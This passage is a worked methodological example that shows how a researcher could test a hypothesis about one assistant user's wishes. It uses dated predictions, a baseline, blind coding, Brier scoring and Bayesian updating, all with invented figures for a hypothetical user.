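These studies predict survey answers, traits or choices in games, and none tests a guess about what one user wants in a particular conversation. The same safeguards apply to such a guess. Suppose a user called Nadia keeps asking an assistant for complete code. A researcher suspects that she wants to learn to program but gives in when a finished solution is available. The numbers below are invented.

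1. **Record the hypothesis and a rival.** On Monday 7 December 2026, the researcher writes down that Nadia wants to understand the code. The rival hypothesis is that she only wants it to work.
2. **State a confidence.** The researcher gives the hypothesis a probability of 70% and the rival 30%.
3. **Make a dated prediction.** For Nadia's next ten coding requests, up to 21 December, the assistant will supply the full code and add the same line each time: "I can explain how this works if you like." If she wants to understand the code, she will accept each offer with probability 0.6. If she only wants it to work, the probability is 0.1.
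4. **Set a baseline.** Other users accept the same offer 20% of the time, so a guess based on the average user is 0.2.
5. **Prevent leaks.** The assistant doesn't see the hypothesis, so it can't steer her. Someone who hasn't seen the predictions decides whether each reply counts as accepting, using a rule written in advance.
6. **Score every forecast.** The researcher uses the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if she accepts and 0 if she doesn't. Lower is better.

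A forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting their honest probability. If the true probability is q, the expected score for predicting p is q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p², which is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating confidence in either direction makes the expected score worse.

The table shows the average score for three possible results.

| Forecast | Accepts 1 of 10 | Accepts 3 of 10 | Accepts 5 of 10 |
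|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to understand (0.6) | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Only wants it to work (0.1) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Average user (0.2) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

If Nadia accepts five or more offers, the hypothesis predicts the result better than both the rival and the baseline. A user with average habits would accept that many only about 3% of the time. If she accepts exactly five, Bayes' rule raises the researcher's confidence from 70% to 99.7%. That figure is too high because it assumes that the two hypotheses are the only possibilities, that 0.6 and 0.1 are correct, and that the ten replies are independent. They might not be independent, since one quiet week with time to read could lead her to accept several offers.

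Three acceptances would be the most instructive result, because the researcher should then suspect that the right explanation isn't on the list. Bayes' rule would still put the hypothesis at 63%, ahead of its rival, but the average-user guess would have predicted Nadia's choices better than either hypothesis. Perhaps she wants to understand the code only when it is for her own project. Testing that new hypothesis would take new predictions and ten new requests.

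No one should ask Nadia what she wants from these conversations until after 21 December, and the question should be open and not mention the hypothesis. If she accepted six explanations and says she is trying to learn, her behaviour and her own account, two quite different kinds of evidence, agree. If she accepted none and gives the same answer, she may be sincere about wanting to learn but not act on that wish, in which case the researcher was wrong about how such a person behaves.

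The researcher needs to test hypotheses about many users to check whether the 70% was well calibrated, because the ten requests test only one hypothesis, which is either right or wrong. If the researcher runs the protocol on 100 hypotheses, each held with 70% confidence, about 70 should beat their rivals. If only 50 do, the researcher should state less confidence about the next user.
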